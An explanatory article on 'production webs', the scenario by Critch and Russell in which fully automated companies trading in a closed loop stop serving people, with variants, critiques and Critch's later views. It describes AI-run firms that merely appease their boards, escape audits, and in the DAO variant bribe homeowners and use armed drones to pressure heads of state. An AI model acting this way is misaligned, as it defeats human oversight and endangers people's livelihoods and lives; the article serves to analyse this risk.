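# Closed-loop production webs: how automated companies trading with each other could stop serving people

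## What a production web is

A production web is a network of fully automated companies that together make all the inputs they need to run. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the scenario in 2021 and reworked it in 2023 with his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell. Companies in a production web would not need people as workers or customers, as companies do today. The worry is that they would keep producing and using up land, water and air, with no reason to leave people enough to live on.

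### The 2021 story

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents the scenario as a short story. ("Multipolar" means that many powerful actors coexist and none dominates.) Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into a "management assistant", a tool that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tool can direct their staff without them and can even settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and up the hierarchy, in some firms as far as the chief executive, and firms that hold back from using it fall behind.

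The closer a firm is to full automation, the faster it fills orders, the more deals it can handle at once and the more inventively it negotiates. As a result, a small economy of trades grows up among mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of company joins them, the "precision manufacturer", whose robots can build almost anything given the right materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can meet all of one another's needs, which closes the loop. One of them develops an engineering version of the management assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the original assistant. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

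People benefit from the web for a while because it sells them an abundance of goods and services at very low prices. Each company's aim looks roughly like "maximizing production" in its own industry. Its real aim is encoded in a large network of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret, and is left over from the training that made the early assistants good at business. Human-run banks can't process the companies' transactions fast enough, so the companies move to purely digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions.

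The companies still have people on their boards of directors, but the directors can no longer tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". A company that serves people has their welfare among its aims, while one that appeases them supplies them only as long as they could otherwise get in its way. Both kinds of company provide cheap goods, so the directors have little evidence to distinguish them. Courts have the same difficulty because antitrust policy in the story follows the consumer welfare standard, under which the test is roughly whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting more goods for less money than ever before.

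By the time people are certain that the companies' aims do not include human survival, the plants are everywhere and well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anybody, and less and less of their activity benefits people. In this version, no company sets out to attack anyone, but farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually dwindle until nobody can live.

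Critch also wrote variants in which software replaces engineers before managers, or in which banks automate and keep up. These end the same way because he thinks the competitive pressure behind them is a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues in the same direction regardless of who carries out each step.

### What the 2023 retelling changes

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023) included the story in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They place it among harms for which no single creator is accountable. Their real-world example of such a harm is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

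The 2023 version keeps most of the plot but gives the companies different goals. In the 2021 version they pursued something like output for its own sake, and it was unclear why any shareholder would have paid for that. In the 2023 version the software learns its goals by emulating human business leaders, and it picks up a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. This is easier to believe, because executives do pursue size and status, and a system trained on their decisions could learn to pursue growth that no owner asked for. Since executives' desire for a bigger firm never quite matched what the owners wanted, the new version also makes it clearer that something has gone wrong inside each company before the web as a whole does any harm.

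In the 2021 version, the loop forms while many of its companies still employ people, whereas in the later version almost every company in the economy has fully automated or shut down before the pattern of trade appears. The later version also adds freight and logistics to the loop, filling a gap in the 2021 list, which had no company to carry goods between the others. It leaves out the digital currencies and the antitrust problem, and audits fail simply because the companies leave few records that a person could follow.

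The largest change is to the ending. The 2021 story ends with extinction, but Critch and Russell stop earlier, when the web is already damaging land, water, air and climate and humanity must decide when and how to shut it down physically. By then people depend on its products, so even the best case brings decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case people and companies fight a war, or people die out before they can organise a defence. Humanity therefore faces a collective action problem. A shutdown that would have done little harm early on becomes ruinous by the time most people want it, and the change is so gradual that a shutdown doesn't seem necessary in any particular year.

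In both versions, people keep buying from the web long after it has stopped employing them, but apart from severance and retirement packages, neither version explains where their money comes from. The stories mention boards of directors but not dividends. Much of the later argument about production webs depends on these two omissions.

### Following steel round the loop

Critch and Russell illustrate the web with a diagram of a few industries that, once automated, could supply one another in a closed loop with no other inputs. Before presenting the diagram, they compare such a loop to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the surrounding sea, produces and consumes without human involvement, and sometimes releases toxins that harm sea life and swimmers. An industrial loop could likewise keep itself going and do harm only as a side effect.

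Following one good, such as steel, around the loop makes it easier to understand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that gives its own version of the story, describes how an automated steel mill, part of the materials industry, would come to choose its iron ore suppliers. The mill's purchasing system requests quotes from hundreds of them. Those with human sales staff take hours or days to check stock and consult a manager, while a few automated ones reply at once with a price and a delivery window. Because delay costs money, the mill buys only from the automated suppliers within months, although nobody there has decided to exclude people.

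An automated freight company carries the finished steel to a precision manufacturer, which turns it into excavators, turbine parts, new trucks and robots. The excavators go to the mine that digs the ore. A utility takes the turbine parts and supplies electricity to the other companies in the loop, and the freight company buys the trucks. A construction company uses some of the robots and more steel to build a second furnace on a site that a real estate company provides, and that furnace makes more steel. Every tonne has gone into equipment for producing or moving more steel, and no person has bought anything at any stage.

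Critch and Russell call their web hypothetical and give no quantities for it, so it remains open whether one cycle of the loop would produce as much steel as it wore out. The web also depends heavily on what the precision manufacturers can make. Neither story mentions a chipmaker, for instance, so the companies that can build "almost anything" would have to build the processors that run the whole web, which is much harder than building trucks.

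### Terms

A *fully automated company* is a firm in which machines do the labour, the management and the dealings with other firms, regardless of who owns it. A "dark" factory, which can run with the lights off because nobody works on the floor, may not qualify, because people may still set its prices, sign its contracts and decide what it builds next.

*Final demand* means purchases by people, or by governments on their behalf. Everything else that companies sell goes to other companies, for use in production. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, gives the distinction an exact form. His model describes an economy in which nobody works or manages, and it consists of a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. The amount of good *i* left over for people is

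$$x_i = e_i + \sum_k z_k\,(m_{k,i} - u_{k,i})$$

Here *e* is the supply of the good that nature provides, *z* is the rate at which process *k* runs, and *m* and *u* are the amounts of the good that the process makes and uses up at a rate of one. If *x* is zero, production uses up all of the good, and McAllester calls the good internal. If *x* is above zero, some of the good reaches consumers, and it is external. For example, an engine that goes only into cars is internal, and the car is external.

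Steel is already a mostly internal good, so we can't tell much about whether a mill serves people from the fact that it sells only to other companies. That depends on whether anything further down the chain is external. Suppose the mill makes 100 tonnes a day and sells 60 to a robot maker and 40 to builders. If the robot maker also produces bicycles that people buy, part of the steel reaches final demand. If it produces only robots for mines and mills, and the builders put up only mines and mills, none of the steel does. McAllester proposes that an automated economy should aim to maximise the value of what people consume, calculated by multiplying each *x* by its market price and adding up the results. A web that left people nothing would score zero on this measure, however much steel its companies traded. The proposal is a standard for what such an economy ought to do, not a prediction of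 what it would do. McAllester deliberately sets aside the problem that the measure gives rich consumers more weight than poor ones.

*Closure* is the degree to which a group of firms makes its own inputs. A fully closed group needs none from outside. A web that made everything except its chips would be nearly closed but would still depend entirely on whoever made the chips. Closure is also independent of final demand. Midway through the 2021 story, the web needs no outside supplier but sells to people on a huge scale.

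A fully closed web still depends on nature. The term *e*, nature's supply, stays in the equation because no company manufactures land or ore. The harm at the end of both stories comes through this term, because a web that had stopped trading with people would still compete with them for land and water.

An *aligned company* is an automated company whose systems do what its human owners would want after careful thought. Routine approval isn't enough, because a board might approve every quarterly report and still, on reflection, be appalled at what the company had become. The definition refers only to owners, so an aligned company could serve its shareholders faithfully and poison a river that other people drink from, as some companies run by humans have.

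### No workers, no customers, no owners

A company can lose its human workers, its human customers or its human owners, and descriptions of automated economies tend to treat these as a single loss. A well-known example, Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. An inventor who believes in technology designed the batteries, workers with families build them, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander first replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, which leaves the company with no human workers but the same human customers and owners. Next, an investment fund controlled by an algorithm takes over the shares, and the batteries start going into trucks that haul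 raw materials. The human owners and customers disappear within a few lines of each other, so it is easy to miss that these are separate losses.

Each can happen without the others. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a newsletter that collects news stories from the internet, sends them out and finds new subscribers, all without human intervention once someone has programmed it. It has no day-to-day workers, but people read it and a person runs the business for her own benefit. An ordinary steel mill, by contrast, may employ thousands and belong to pension savers without ever selling to the public, although in today's economy its steel eventually reaches people in cars and kitchens.

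Examples of a company without owners are harder to find. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program that takes payment in digital currency and offers a cut of each fare to anyone who lends it computing power. Human drivers would work through it and human passengers would pay it, but nobody would need to own it. His investment fund is a less clear example than it looks, since an algorithm can control a fund whose money still belongs to human savers. A person might likewise own shares in a company for years without any practical way to direct it.

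A production web has no human workers by definition, but it could still have human owners or customers. If it had human owners but no human customers, the owners would be reinvesting everything, and they would stay rich on paper as long as they could still draw on the wealth. If it had human customers but no human owners, the customers would need money to spend, perhaps from a state pension or a tax on the web. Only a web with neither has no economic ties to people. Critch's 2021 story ends roughly there, although he never describes the shareholders losing their shares.

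### Where the idea came from

Fiction described similar systems earlier. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) recounts how, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, people keep only the most senior posts, and the robots eventually rise up. Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) is closer to a production web because its machines don't revolt. Five years after a world war, a network of automatic factories is still making and delivering food and consumer goods to the survivors, who can no longer give it orders. They try and fail to persuade it to shut down before it uses up every resource. They then set neighbouring factories fighting over scarce materials, but discover that a ruined one is sending out metal seeds that will make miniature factories. Critch notes that the story resembles the fastest version of his own, in which factories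 build more factories, each in about six hours, and begin to cover the Earth.

Dick's factories carry on a wartime job, whereas the "ascended economy" that Alexander described in 2016, and that Critch credits as a forerunner, runs on commerce. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies. Alexander doubted that such an economy would cut itself off from people except by accident, because companies are created to meet human demand, directly or indirectly. In Critch's story, the separation happens without an accident, through thousands of sensible decisions to buy from whichever supplier responds first.

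## The view that competition closes the loop and leaves people out

Critch and Russell think the story is plausible even though any one of those buying decisions could have gone the other way, because all the decisions have the same cause. A company has to keep up with its fastest competitors to stay in business, since one of them will take its orders if it doesn't. On this view, a production web could form without anybody wanting one or making a serious mistake.

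### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* explains the idea with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the walk is robust. Different people drift to the front along the way, and whoever is in front tends to pick the route while the rest tend to follow. The walk is also agent-agnostic, because the group reaches the restaurant no matter who leads.

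Critch argues that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going, since the friend will otherwise keep rejoining the others. He suspects that some dangers from AI work the same way. Aligning or shutting down one company would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

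Critch argues that a process this steady probably has a control loop behind it, meaning a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, competitive pressure makes the corrections. If a supplier loses the steel mill's orders because its sales staff reply too slowly, it can copy its faster rivals, shrink or close. Any of these raises the share of trade that machines handle. The pressure is the same whether the slow part of the business is an old computer or a person. Critch counts people among the "slower and less powerful production processes" that it would eliminate.

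He advises against thinking of the pressure as an agent with a plan. He finds the concept useful because someone who has found the control loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing whose jobs will go first. That person can also look for ways to weaken the loop.

### What changes between the versions

Critch's three variants of the story change who does what, and when. In the engineering-first version, the new algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, so engineers automate their own work before managers automate theirs. Some companies use this coding tool to build software that negotiates with customers and suppliers. Later, one company develops a tool that decides what to build next and passes instructions to the coding software. The companies end up with both kinds of tool, as in the original story, but the tools arrive in the opposite order.

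Human institutions have a better chance in the version where banks adapt. Some banks automate so that they can handle the companies' transactions, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves the companies' objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their output, exports and supply of goods boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose significance. When people eventually ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Competition in this version puts pressure on states as well as firms, which makes the process harder to escape than in the original.

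The fast version replaces companies with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which software makes the decisions and programs on a shared digital ledger make the payments. A fictional firm called CoinMart wants people to use its new currency, so it publishes bargaining software that developers can use to create DAOs. These search the web for deals that other parties would profit from, broker them by email and take a cut. There are five DAOs after a month and dozens after two. By day 150, they have deals with almost every major company. In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys control of large real estate companies and starts building free solar-powered homes and robotic farms. Early in the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

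| Version | What machines take over first | What happens to human-run banks | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Companies switch to digital currencies | Lose track of the transactions |
| Engineering first | Engineers' work | As in the original | As in the original |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some automate and keep the business | Demand reports, then compete to host the companies |
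| DAOs | Bargaining and deal-making | DAOs use a digital currency from the first day | Respond slowly because the DAOs seem beneficial |

In all four versions, people hand over more and more work and enjoy cheap or free goods. They understand what has happened only once the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to stop. The first three versions take years, but in the fourth, each of the DAOs' factories produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. This is the least believable number in the stories, because the supply of ore, power and processors would have to grow just as quickly.

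The four endings agree because Critch wrote them that way. The variants show that the plot doesn't depend on the order in which jobs disappear, but they can't show that real competition would be strong enough to drive it. On this point, Critch claims only that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the background market forces realistic. He also leaves out the variations a sceptic would want to see, in which customers refuse to deal with automated firms, shareholders successfully order a company to stop, or a firm with human staff keeps its market because buyers trust it more.

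The DAO version also fits the theory less well than the others, because an investigator could identify some of its organisations as culprits. They run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make them more willing to deal. They give cars and yachts to homeowners who might press for regulation, and they send armed drones to pressure some heads of state to give up their nuclear weapons. The disaster therefore no longer looks like the result of everybody's trade alone.

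DAOs of this kind were fiction in 2021. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats something similar as an emerging prospect, describing AI systems that earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. It sets out stages by which today's software agents might reach that point and discusses how existing techniques could supply the components. Such an agent would resemble an early DAO from Critch's story, earning its money from deals online. It would still be far from closure, because it would have to buy computing power and electricity from others.

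### The four steps

In their analysis of the 2023 story, Critch and Russell reduce it to four steps:

1. AI spread during a period when it was helpful to the people using it.
2. Control passed gradually from people to AI systems, because competition pushed institutions (a) to automate internally so as to operate faster and (b) to make deals faster by favouring other fully automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow the technology down or stop it.
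4. Once the loop had closed, production and consumption gave the companies in it no incentive to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

The claims about the spread of AI and the handover of control are economic. Researchers could check them by measuring how much firms save by automating and whether automated firms prefer to trade with one another. The claim about the failure to slow down concerns collective action, which depends on politics as much as on markets. The last step is mostly economic, because it concerns the incentives that remain after the loop closes.

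The preference for automated partners matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. If companies only automated internally, the economy could become very efficient and still sell everything to people. For people to be left out, companies must also come to trade with each other instead of with people, and speed explains only part of that change. A mill has good reason to drop a supplier who takes two days to answer an email, but much less reason to drop a customer who pays the listed price, because selling to a person through an automated shop causes no delay. So the analysis explains how people would stop being suppliers better than it explains how they would stop being customers. They would stop being customers only if they ran out of money or if the companies pursued something they valued more than sales.

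As worded, the last step is also narrower than the story. It is only the claim that production and consumption would no longer give companies a reason to look after people. Laws or human shareholders might still give them one, as long as somebody could enforce the laws or the shareholders' instructions. Lacking a reason to prevent harm is also not enough to cause it. In the stories, the harm comes from competition for the land, water and air that people need.

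The argument also depends on people failing to act together in time. Even if the economics were right, a population that agreed early enough could slow the handover. In the 2023 story the damage builds too gradually for that, and in the variant with adapting banks a country that acts alone loses business to its neighbours. Critch and Russell see a similar weakness in existing privacy laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation. They write that unless more countries adopt such rules, the rules may determine where harmful algorithms run, but not whether they do.

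### Why fixing one company would not be enough

Critch held a version of this view before he wrote the stories. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) reports that he thought existential risk was most likely to come from "externalities" (harms to people outside a transaction) when many AI systems and the people behind them compete.

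The 2023 classification by Critch and Russell builds on the same thought. It files the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", just after a smaller story of this type. An algorithm predicts from public information whether a person is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use it too, notice the link between unemployment and theft, and arrest more of the unemployed. The algorithm learns from reports of these arrests and rates the same people as even riskier. Each employer and police force uses a tool that makes reasonable predictions, but together they help make those predictions come true.

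Testing a single system would miss a problem of this sort. Critch and Russell give a milder example elsewhere in the paper. A bot that persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park has given good advice, but a million copies doing so on the same day would make the park so crowded that it became unpleasant or even dangerous. Similarly, an inspector who visited one automated steel mill would see that it had bought ore from the supplier with the best offer, and would find nothing to correct.

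A correction might not last in any case. In an invented example, two freight companies each make a profit of 10 with human dispatchers. If one automates alone, it makes 14 and the other makes 4. If both automate, they compete on price and make 8 each. Each company makes more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and end up poorer than when they started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and persuading one manager to hold back would only cut that company's profit from 8 to 4. Grey and Segerie describe the same trap in their retelling, where companies can't slow down alone without losing market position. They add that the companies never plan to automate fully, but get there by making one department after another more efficient.

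This argument works best when many independent companies make their own choices, but in the stories a few organisations have much more influence than the rest. CoinMart writes the bargaining software for all the early DAOs, and a handful of technology companies sell the original management assistants. If the companies in a web ran on software from a few developers, a change by those developers would reach thousands of companies at once, and none would fall behind the others by accepting it. The developers would face competition too, but anyone seeking such a change would have far fewer parties to persuade.

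### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch explains what went wrong in his stories in two ways. The explanation by agents is that many companies and people contributed to the disaster, though none was the main cause. The explanation by process is that competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from control of the world, and then from existence. He compares the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body correctly.

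The two explanations suggest different remedies. The one based on agents suggests giving every company and AI system a strong enough preference against pushing people aside. In the freight example, this would mean making both managers care about keeping people in charge. The explanation based on process suggests lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways of dealing. For the freight companies, this would mean an enforceable agreement, or a law, that stopped either one from gaining by automating first.

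*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* recommends changing both the agents and the process, and describes both remedies as arguably necessary. Changing the agents works only if it reaches nearly all of them, because any it misses would take business from the rest. Changing the process is difficult because, as Critch admits, nobody has worked out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be in a given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

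Critch acknowledges that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. He cites policy research that found historical races to the top and to the bottom, with results that differed by industry. He also supports a proposal for private regulators to compete with one another under government supervision, which he regards as a robust process that would protect people. If the direction of a race depends on its rules, then competitive pressure alone doesn't determine whether people are left out, and the claim becomes that competition under today's rules pushes toward that outcome.

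The economics paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar drift that does not depend on factories. It warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output explodes while people have less and less say. Because firms can measure only some of what they want, the paper argues, automated systems use up real resources to do well on the measures. The gap between the measures and what people intended then grows through ordinary cost-cutting, with no crisis to draw attention to it. This supports Critch's view that normal business decisions could be enough to leave people out. However, the paper is more hopeful than Critch about the remedy. It calls for better ways to verify what machines produce, and it expects lasting advantage to go to firms that can certify output, insure it and take on the liability when it fails. If that is right, competition would reward at least some of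 the checking that Critch expects it to remove.

A sharper disagreement is about which explanation matters more. One reviewer of Critch's essay, who shared doubts that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised in the comments, accepted that dangers without a culprit exist but thought that the biggest ones come from agents and that the essay distracts from them. Another reviewer thought the essay so important that they had required everyone they mentored on alignment to study it, because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require one AI to take over the world.

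### Oil companies, colonies and ants

Critch and Russell think an AI industry could become hard to control, perhaps much more quickly than earlier industries did. They acknowledge that it may seem odd to call an industry a threat to the world, but they offer several precedents. People built the fossil fuel industry, yet it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies in many jurisdictions interfere with regulation. The same was true of tobacco for many years.

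Oil and tobacco are good evidence that people can fail to restrain an industry after they know it is harmful, but they tell us little about an industry that has stopped needing people. Both industries drew much of their political strength from human customers who wanted the product, workers who wanted to keep their jobs and shareholders who wanted dividends. A closed web would have no workers to defend it, and perhaps no human customers or shareholders either. It could still be hard to stop if people relied on it for food and power, though that would be a different source of strength. Particular companies did the lobbying for oil and tobacco, so neither case is an example of harm without an identifiable culprit.

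Colonies are a closer parallel to closure. Many started out dependent on a home nation and later became independent enough to revolt. This shows that whoever controls a colony's supplies can lose that control as the colony learns to supply itself. But colonists wanted self-government and organised to get it, whereas the companies in the main stories drift away from humanity without intending to. Independence also didn't usually ruin the home nation. Britain went on trading with the United States after losing the war, and both grew richer. The comparison would support the end of Critch's story only if it involved a former colony that took over the land and water its home nation lived on.

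The last precedent comes from biology. Some species of ants feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, which leaves them, in the paper's word, "enslaved" to protecting the trees. Critch and Russell use the ants to show how people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't get rid of it even if it harmed them. The comparison works for that purpose, but the tree benefits from feeding the ants because they protect it. People who depended on a closed web would be in a worse position than the ants, because they would have nothing to offer in return.

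Each precedent supports part of the case, but none shows an industry that stopped needing people and then harmed them. Critch and Russell also mention a case that points the other way. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health, and no consumer would notice the effect of any one meal. Food regulators now prevent this through testing, classification and strict record-keeping. The harm from lead was gradual and hard to see, like the early harm from a production web, and people still acted together against it. The regulators had an easier task, though, because the food companies were slow enough to inspect and still needed the public to buy from them.

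### Do firms really choose the most efficient method?

The reviewer who warmly recommended the essay also objected that its stories assume a large part of the economy always can, and always does, switch to the most efficient method. Real companies are often less nimble, since large ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to changes. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems, but Critch's later versions don't discuss them in detail.

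Part of the answer is that competition can favor automated firms even when most managers are slow or sentimental. Suppose that fully automated firms make 5% of a country's output and grow by 20% a year, while all the others grow by 2%. The automated firms would make half of the output after about 18 years. If loyal customers and stubborn managers held the automated firms' growth down to 11%, reaching half would take about 35 years. The delay could be valuable, but such resistance prevents the outcome only if it stops automated firms from outgrowing the rest. The 2023 version also assumes that automated firms outgrow the rest. In it, companies that insist on human workers fall behind because they can't match their competitors' prices.

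Customers' objections would also reach some parts of the web more easily than others. People can refuse to buy from a shop without human staff, but they are unlikely to know which mill made the steel in their car or whether software negotiated the price of the ore. The industries in Critch's loop sell mostly to other businesses, so public disapproval would have to pass through several companies before it had any effect.

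The complaint about inefficient firms is harder to answer, because a closed loop needs every link. Competition removes a slow firm only if it has a faster competitor, and several of the industries on Critch's list often lack one. An electricity grid is usually a local monopoly, and a landowner can refuse to sell. If the grid company keeps its human managers for forty years, the other companies have to wait or work around it. In the stories, they work around the banks by adopting digital currencies, and an automated manufacturer could build its own power station. But it would still need a site and probably a permit, and people would control both. Inefficiency in a few well-protected places could therefore keep a web from closing long after most of the economy had automated, though it wouldn't stop the firms inside the web from replacing their workers.

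### What Critch has written since

The most detailed later statement is *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). By then Critch called the danger "industrial dehumanization". He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can, and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to AI and then die out, most likely because enough industries had automated to sustain an economy without people. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The figures imply that if humanity survived the first danger, it would still have about a 77% chance of dying from the second (50 out of the remaining 65). These are personal estimates, and he doesn't derive them from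 a model.

The essay also changes the explanation. In 2021, competition was enough to drive the process, whoever took part. In 2024, Critch says he expects extinction because some people will be content to let it happen. He calls their attitude "successionism", which means accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He predicts that between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate the change, and that doing so will make them more powerful until they too are dead. His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not from a survey. He concludes from these conversations that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals.

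The new explanation supplements the old one, which left it unclear why everyone would keep going if nearly all of them would hate the result. A small minority that didn't mind the result could keep going when others stopped, and competition would reward them for it. But this makes the process less agent-agnostic than Critch first suggested, since it now matters a good deal who takes part.

His remedy has also become more concrete. He wants the world to permanently prioritize industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive and well. Critch describes the aim as regulatory capture by humanity, in which people act as a special interest group relative to machines. He works on a healthcare business partly for this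 reason.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One asked how people could keep hold of regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines almost by definition. Critch thereby conceded that human-serving industries would have to preserve the human power that their own survival depends on. Another reader thought that machines could expand so much faster that anything specific to people would soon be tiny by comparison. A third objection bears on the claim that people couldn't agree to slow down. This reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The difficulty would then be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it, and AI might help with both.

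Critch has never claimed to know how to do that. When a forum reader asked for a story in which humanity avoids extinction, he said he had none. His best guess, which he said was not an optimistic one, was a worldwide framework of rules or norms for all use of computing power, with special treatment for human brains.

Critch's profile on the forum LessWrong lists no posts from 2025, and his two essays from early 2026 are more about cooperation than industry. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) examines how people who can't communicate can choose the same answer. Two friends who must meet in Paris but haven't arranged a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, and they will be more confident if each knows that the other is guessing too. Critch suggests that very different intelligences, human and artificial, could settle on shared norms in a similar way.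 That could help in finding more cooperative ways of dealing, but the friends both want to meet, whereas a company may gain by breaking a norm that its rivals keep. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026), he argues that groups of people or machines are more likely to destroy each other if they expect to be enemies. If so, telling people that a war with automated companies is coming could make the worst ending of the 2023 story more likely.

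Throughout these later writings, Critch denies that making AI obedient would solve the problem. In June 2024, Critch argued that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity, because the effect depends on who applies the results and how. The healthcare essay applies this argument to the economy. An AI system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still help build an economy without people, if the owner didn't care whether people survived.

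## The view that aligned companies go on serving people

Most owners care whether people survive, if only because they are people themselves. Several of Critch's readers thought this was enough to refute his story. If every automated company does what its owners want, and the owners want to go on living, it is hard to see who would order the last farmland built over. Scott Alexander had argued five years earlier that companies can't easily lose their connection to people because of how they come into existence. Paul Christiano based his argument, in 2021, on what a well-built AI system would do for its owner.

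### How a company comes to exist

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander starts with a world that has people but no companies. The first company has to sell to people, because they are the only buyers. The next companies can sell to the first one, and later ones can sell to those. For example, a bakery sells bread to people, a mill sells flour to the bakery, and a quarry sells millstones to the mill. The quarry may never deal with the people who eat the bread, but it would not exist without them. Alexander concludes that every company serves human demand, directly or indirectly, unless a group of companies accidentally starts to supply itself. He thinks nobody would set up such a loop on purpose, because no customer wants one. A very rich person could pay for it but would have no reason to.

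He applies the same reasoning to investment. People fund the first company. If that company buys shares in a second, which buys shares in a third, the chain of ownership still ends with people. He calls them the "stockholders of last resort", though he says he isn't sure the argument is right.

Alexander allows for a few owners that aren't human. A philanthropist might set up a fully automated charity to support mathematical research, so that 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy were the charity's and the rest were still people's. The charity's influence would be proportional to its money, so that influence would stay small as long as the charity's wealth grew no faster than everyone else's. Growth alone wouldn't cut people off either. An economy that had spread across the galaxy would still be serving its few billion customers, even if it did so wastefully by fetching them glacier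 water from Pluto because it had found nothing better to do for them.

The historical argument is weak because a company's origins don't determine whom it serves now. The quarry needed bakers when it opened, but it could later sell all its stone to a company that builds more quarries. Money ties the quarry to people from one year to the next. If people stopped buying bread, the bakery couldn't pay the mill and the mill couldn't pay the quarry. But this holds only while the chain ends with people buying something, and Alexander describes a case where it doesn't. One company makes mining robots from steel and takes payment in steel, while another uses mining robots to produce steel and takes payment in robots. The two could trade forever, whether or not anybody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander doesn't claim to know whether an entire economy could become a closed loop like this, but he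 notes that one such loop would be enough.

He mentions a real accidental loop, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until they priced a book on fly genetics at more than $20 million. That loop only changed a price on a website, so it's weak evidence that companies could accidentally form a loop that mines ore.

The loop in Critch's story doesn't need such an accident. It forms from purchases that each had a willing buyer, so loops could appear even if nobody wanted one. Partial loops already exist, since some steel goes into the machines that dig ore for more steel. These loops don't harm people by excluding them, because much of what they produce leaves the loop, as cars for customers or dividends for investors. The important questions are where the surplus goes and who decides, and the history of companies can't settle them.

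### A hundred small mismatches

Alexander saw one other way companies could stop serving people. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a supplier of raw materials from the nearest human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the layer before it wants. The hundredth company might then be doing something no person has any use for. He mentioned plans to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He couldn't tell whose needs that would serve.

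Small mismatches add up much faster when they all go in the same direction. Suppose there are a hundred layers of companies, and each turns one degree from the course of the layer before it. If every turn is to the left, the last company is heading 100 degrees away from where people wanted it to go, which is slightly backwards. If each turn is left or right at random, most of them cancel out, and the last company is typically only about 10 degrees off.

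Buyers also correct errors along the way, because they can reject a delivery that doesn't suit them. Only mismatches that they don't notice or don't mind get through. The hundredth company would therefore end up far from serving people only if the errors shared a direction and buyers accepted them. This could plausibly happen in the 2023 version of the production web, where the software learns from business leaders to pursue size and market share, and would learn much the same thing at every firm. But then the number of layers hardly matters, because a company that sold directly to the public could have the same fault.

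The floating platforms illustrate a different problem. They might be of no use to any customer, but their profits would still go to the human investors who own them.

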